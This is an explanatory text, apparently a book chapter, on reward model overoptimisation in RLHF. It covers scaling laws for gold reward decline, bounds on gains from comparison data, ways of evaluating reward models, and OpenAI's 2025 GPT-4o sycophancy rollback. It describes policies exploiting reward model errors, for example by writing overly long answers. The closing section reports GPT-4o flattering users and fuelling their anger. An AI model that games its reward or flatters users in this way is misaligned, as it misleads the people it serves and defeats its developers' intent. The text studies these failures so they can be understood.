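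Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain, so engineers who use distance as a safety limit need a different limit for each method. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early, and it did not raise the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why the gold reward falls

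Gao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In one, the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Optimisation then selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happens to raise the learned reward. If $r$ is the correlation between the two rewards, the gold reward rises $r^2$ times as much as the learned reward. At a correlation of 0.8, 64% of the apparent gain is real. This kind of noise makes the learned reward overstate the gain, but it cannot make the gold reward fall.

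They attribute the fall to the reward model's errors on responses unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the optimised policy will eventually write answers that are much too long. They think such errors account for most of the $\beta$ term. Karwowski and colleagues show geometrically that the true return can also fall without any unfamiliar responses, when training runs out of harmless ways to raise the learned reward.

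### What later experiments revised

Gao and colleagues could not say how far a given number of comparisons allows a policy to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose an answer. They imagine that every possible response has a gold reward drawn at random from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ responses, and only a fraction $p$ of all responses are suitable answers to a given prompt. The data give no reason to expect any other response to be better than average. A policy can therefore gain at most about as much as the best of $2pM$ random draws. If the policy may also move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in gold reward is at most

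$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Their largest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. If comparisons for one prompt gave no information about the others, $pM$ would be 300 and the limit would be 3.6 standard deviations. Twice as many comparisons would raise the limit to 3.8, and ten times as many to 4.2. Extra comparisons raise the limit so little because the best of a large sample improves very slowly as the sample grows, even though the error of a learned reward can shrink much faster.

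The formula also gives a rough stopping point. In this example, increasing the divergence beyond 6.4 cannot raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$, because a smaller $K$ wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

With a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. It also fitted better than linear or square-root growth in every setting, including with noisy labels, which is more informative because many formulas fit a smooth rising curve well. The bound limits the gain but does not predict how steeply the gold reward falls once a policy has moved too far. An engineer would also have to estimate $p$, which depends on how well the reward model generalises from one prompt to another.

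Engineers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Suppose they divide a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stretches and train a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, each stretch contributes $(d/k)(\alpha - \beta\log(d/k))$. The total is

$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k),$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than with a single reward model. Three rounds add $1.1\,\beta d$, and it takes nine rounds to add the same amount again.

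Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran such rounds with a gold reward. Overoptimisation decreased over successive rounds as the learned rewards came closer to the gold one, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for optimisation. These experiments are the closest thing to a test of Karwowski and colleagues' proposal to alternate between training the policy and improving the reward. That method is sure to reach the best policy only if engineers can make the reward's error as small as necessary, which the researchers could not do in these experiments.

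The reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues needs no new labels. Over three random seeds on the summarisation task, their full method beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training, although their other changes to the training may again explain much of the gain. They also repeated the experiment using GPT-4.1 nano, a general-purpose language model, for both the labels and the final judgement. The win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. This was a single run, but it suggests the improvement did not depend on one particular gold reward model.

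### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Engineers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, because training a policy on every candidate is expensive. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this works. They trained ten reward models on comparisons with different shares of the labels flipped. They then used each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 combinations.

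For each combination, they trained one policy $\hat\pi$ on the learned reward and another, $\pi_{\text{gold}}$, directly on the gold reward with the same settings. Starting from the policy $\pi_0$, they measured what share of the possible gain the learned reward had delivered:

$$\frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Wen and colleagues call this a measure of regret, although a higher value means a better policy. Its rank correlation with accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Always training on the most accurate of the nine rewards would have done about as well in the ranking as always getting the second-best policy.

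These correlations may be inflated, because the ten models differed mainly in how much random noise their labels contained. Accuracy measures random noise well, but it is worse at measuring systematic errors, such as a preference for flattery. The 90 combinations also reuse the same ten models, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

The choice of test data also mattered. Under best-of-n, results on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on maths prompts, but only 0.29 with accuracy on chat prompts. Testing five responses per prompt instead of two helped slightly. A standard measure of calibration predicted results poorly, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for reinforcement learning. Good calibration on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that optimising a reward will give good results.

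Studies of publicly available reward models disagree about whether benchmark scores predict results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training, possibly because these models had become so similar in accuracy that other differences mattered more. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests six dimensions of preference separately and reports a strong correlation between its scores and the quality of the trained language models.

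Malik and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with the results of best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, the scores were helpful but not sufficient. Even a high-scoring reward model could lead to much worse results if it was built on a different family of language models from the policy. They therefore advise against simply choosing the top-ranked reward model.

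### Why two equally accurate rewards can train different policies

If errors were only independent normal noise, accuracy would be enough to predict the outcome. As with the experts' choices earlier, accuracy would give the angle $\theta$ between the two rewards, and the real share of the apparent gain would be $\cos^2\theta$. This share is 35% at an accuracy of 70%, 65% at 80% and 90% at 90%. Wen and colleagues calculated this relationship numerically, compared it with their best-of-n results and found clear outliers. With one gold reward, optimisation hardly ever lowered the gold score. With another, optimising nearly any of the learned rewards eventually lowered it, although some of these learned rewards were about as accurate as those in the first group.

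One reason is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although a mistake about which response is best harms an optimised policy more than a mistake about which is worst. In the earlier example with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, both learned rewards put two of the three pairs in the right order, but one led a fully optimised policy to the mediocre response and the other led it to the best one.

Wen and colleagues found that, for reinforcement learning, the most predictive test pairs matched a response near the top of the gold ranking with one from the middle. For best-of-n, which optimised less strongly, pairs from the middle and the bottom were more predictive. A benchmark in which the wrong answers are easy to spot may therefore be a poor predictor of how a heavily optimised policy performs.

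The second reason is the size of the gaps between rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. They measure this by the *reward variance*, which is the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own responses. Their lower bound on the time needed for a fixed improvement is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times longer.

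Suppose the chatbot gives each of the three responses a third of the time and, very rarely, produces gibberish. One learned reward assigns the three responses 1, 0.99 and 0.98 and gibberish −1, so it ranks everything correctly. Another assigns the three responses 0, 1 and −1, which puts the best two in the wrong order. Policy-gradient training raises a response's log-odds at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. At the start, the true return therefore rises 50 times faster with the second reward than with the first. Only the first reward would lead to the best response with unlimited training, but engineers usually stop long before that.

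Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a public reward model as the gold reward. They trained five learned rewards on different mixtures of data. Some comparisons were between the policy's own responses, and the others came from UltraFeedback, whose responses other models had written. They also built a reward that kept the gold ranking but compressed the gaps. All rewards had the same overall scale:

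| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

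Training on the compressed reward raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the gold reward. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

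The negative correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which Razin and colleagues had designed to be accurate but slow to optimise, so they do not mean that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under learned rewards than under the gold reward, and sometimes fell. Training on more accurate rewards also reached a given gold score with less movement away from the starting policy. High variance does not guarantee a good reward. In a second experiment, with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate, so the gold score did not improve as much.

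In the table, the reward trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the policy's own responses, which suggests that engineers should test a reward on the policy's responses. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent advantage in doing this. The results may differ because Wen and colleagues varied only the labels, so a model that was good on one kind of response was probably good on the others too. The result from Razin and colleagues is more relevant when reward models are trained on different datasets, as they are in public rankings.

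Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward can clearly separate the typical responses of one language model and give nearly equal scores to those of another. Razin and colleagues prove that the better of two rewards can change with the starting policy, and in their experiments the best public reward model differed from one language model to the next. No single number for a reward model can therefore fully predict how well it will train every policy. This dependence may partly explain why Malik and colleagues found that the reward model and the policy should come from the same family.

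Best-of-n sampling does not have this problem because it uses only the ranking of the responses, so a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for it, however small the gaps. This fits the higher correlations that both Wen and colleagues and Malik and colleagues found for best-of-n.

### Training a new policy on an old reward

A policy trained alongside a learned reward may behave well even if that reward would mislead a new policy, as in Gleave and colleagues' PointMaze experiment. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this by freezing the finished reward and training a new, randomly initialised policy on it. They call the original policy the *sampler* and the new one the *relearner*.

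McKinney and colleagues' first test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained the sampler for between 1 million and 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More training made the sampler better but the relearner worse. They suggest that a skilled sampler mostly produces examples of good running, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons that show how to get from falling over to running. A relearner has to start from falling over, a stage the sampler has already passed.

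A simpler environment has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for being in the inner room. The sampler usually stays there, so the data contain little information about the outer room. Some of the learned rewards happened to give a square in the outer room a higher value than any square in the inner room. The sampler's behaviour did not reveal the problem, but some relearners went to that square and earned almost no true reward.

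Averaging the rewards of five networks removed the failures. In all 20 runs, the relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers hardly changed. The networks' false peaks were in different places, so averaging lowered them. Averaging helps only with errors that the networks do not share. It is uncertain how far the results apply to language models, because both environments are very simple and extra practice for the sampler did not noticeably increase the failures in the small grid environments.

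These results show both weaknesses of the rollout method, which scores a reward by the policy trained on it. In HalfCheetah, rewards whose samplers ran well would have passed this test, although they could not train a new policy. The compressed reward built by Razin and colleagues ranked every response correctly but would have failed the test after a short training run.

When a trained policy behaves badly, the learned return can help show whether the reward or the optimiser was at fault. If the learned return is still low after training, but a longer run or a different algorithm raises it, the optimiser was at fault. If the learned return is high and trusted judges dislike the behaviour, the reward is wrong. If the learned return is high and the judges approve, the engineer knows only that the reward worked for this policy and training run. Training several new policies from scratch would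 be a stronger test, but it would take several times as much compute.

With a gold reward, researchers can also train a second policy on it and compare that policy with the one trained on the learned reward, as Wen and colleagues did. This comparison does not completely remove the optimiser's effect. A learned reward can train a policy faster than the gold reward for a while, so Wen and colleagues' measure can exceed 100%, even though no reward can be more correct than the gold one.

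### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In 2025, engineers at OpenAI weighed this kind of evidence for a real product. On 25 April, the company released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

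The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results and the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

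The user trial was a poor check on this error. If users' ratings reward agreeable answers, users in a trial are likely to prefer an agreeable model too, so the trial would have the same bias as the training signal. The expert testers' evidence was more independent, but it was an impression rather than a measurement. This one case cannot show how often such impressions are right, because OpenAI would not have publicly explained an update that testers disliked but users were happy with. OpenAI nevertheless said it would in future block a release over qualitative concerns, even if its user trials looked good. Its account includes no estimate of how far the combined reward had moved from the behaviour OpenAI intended.
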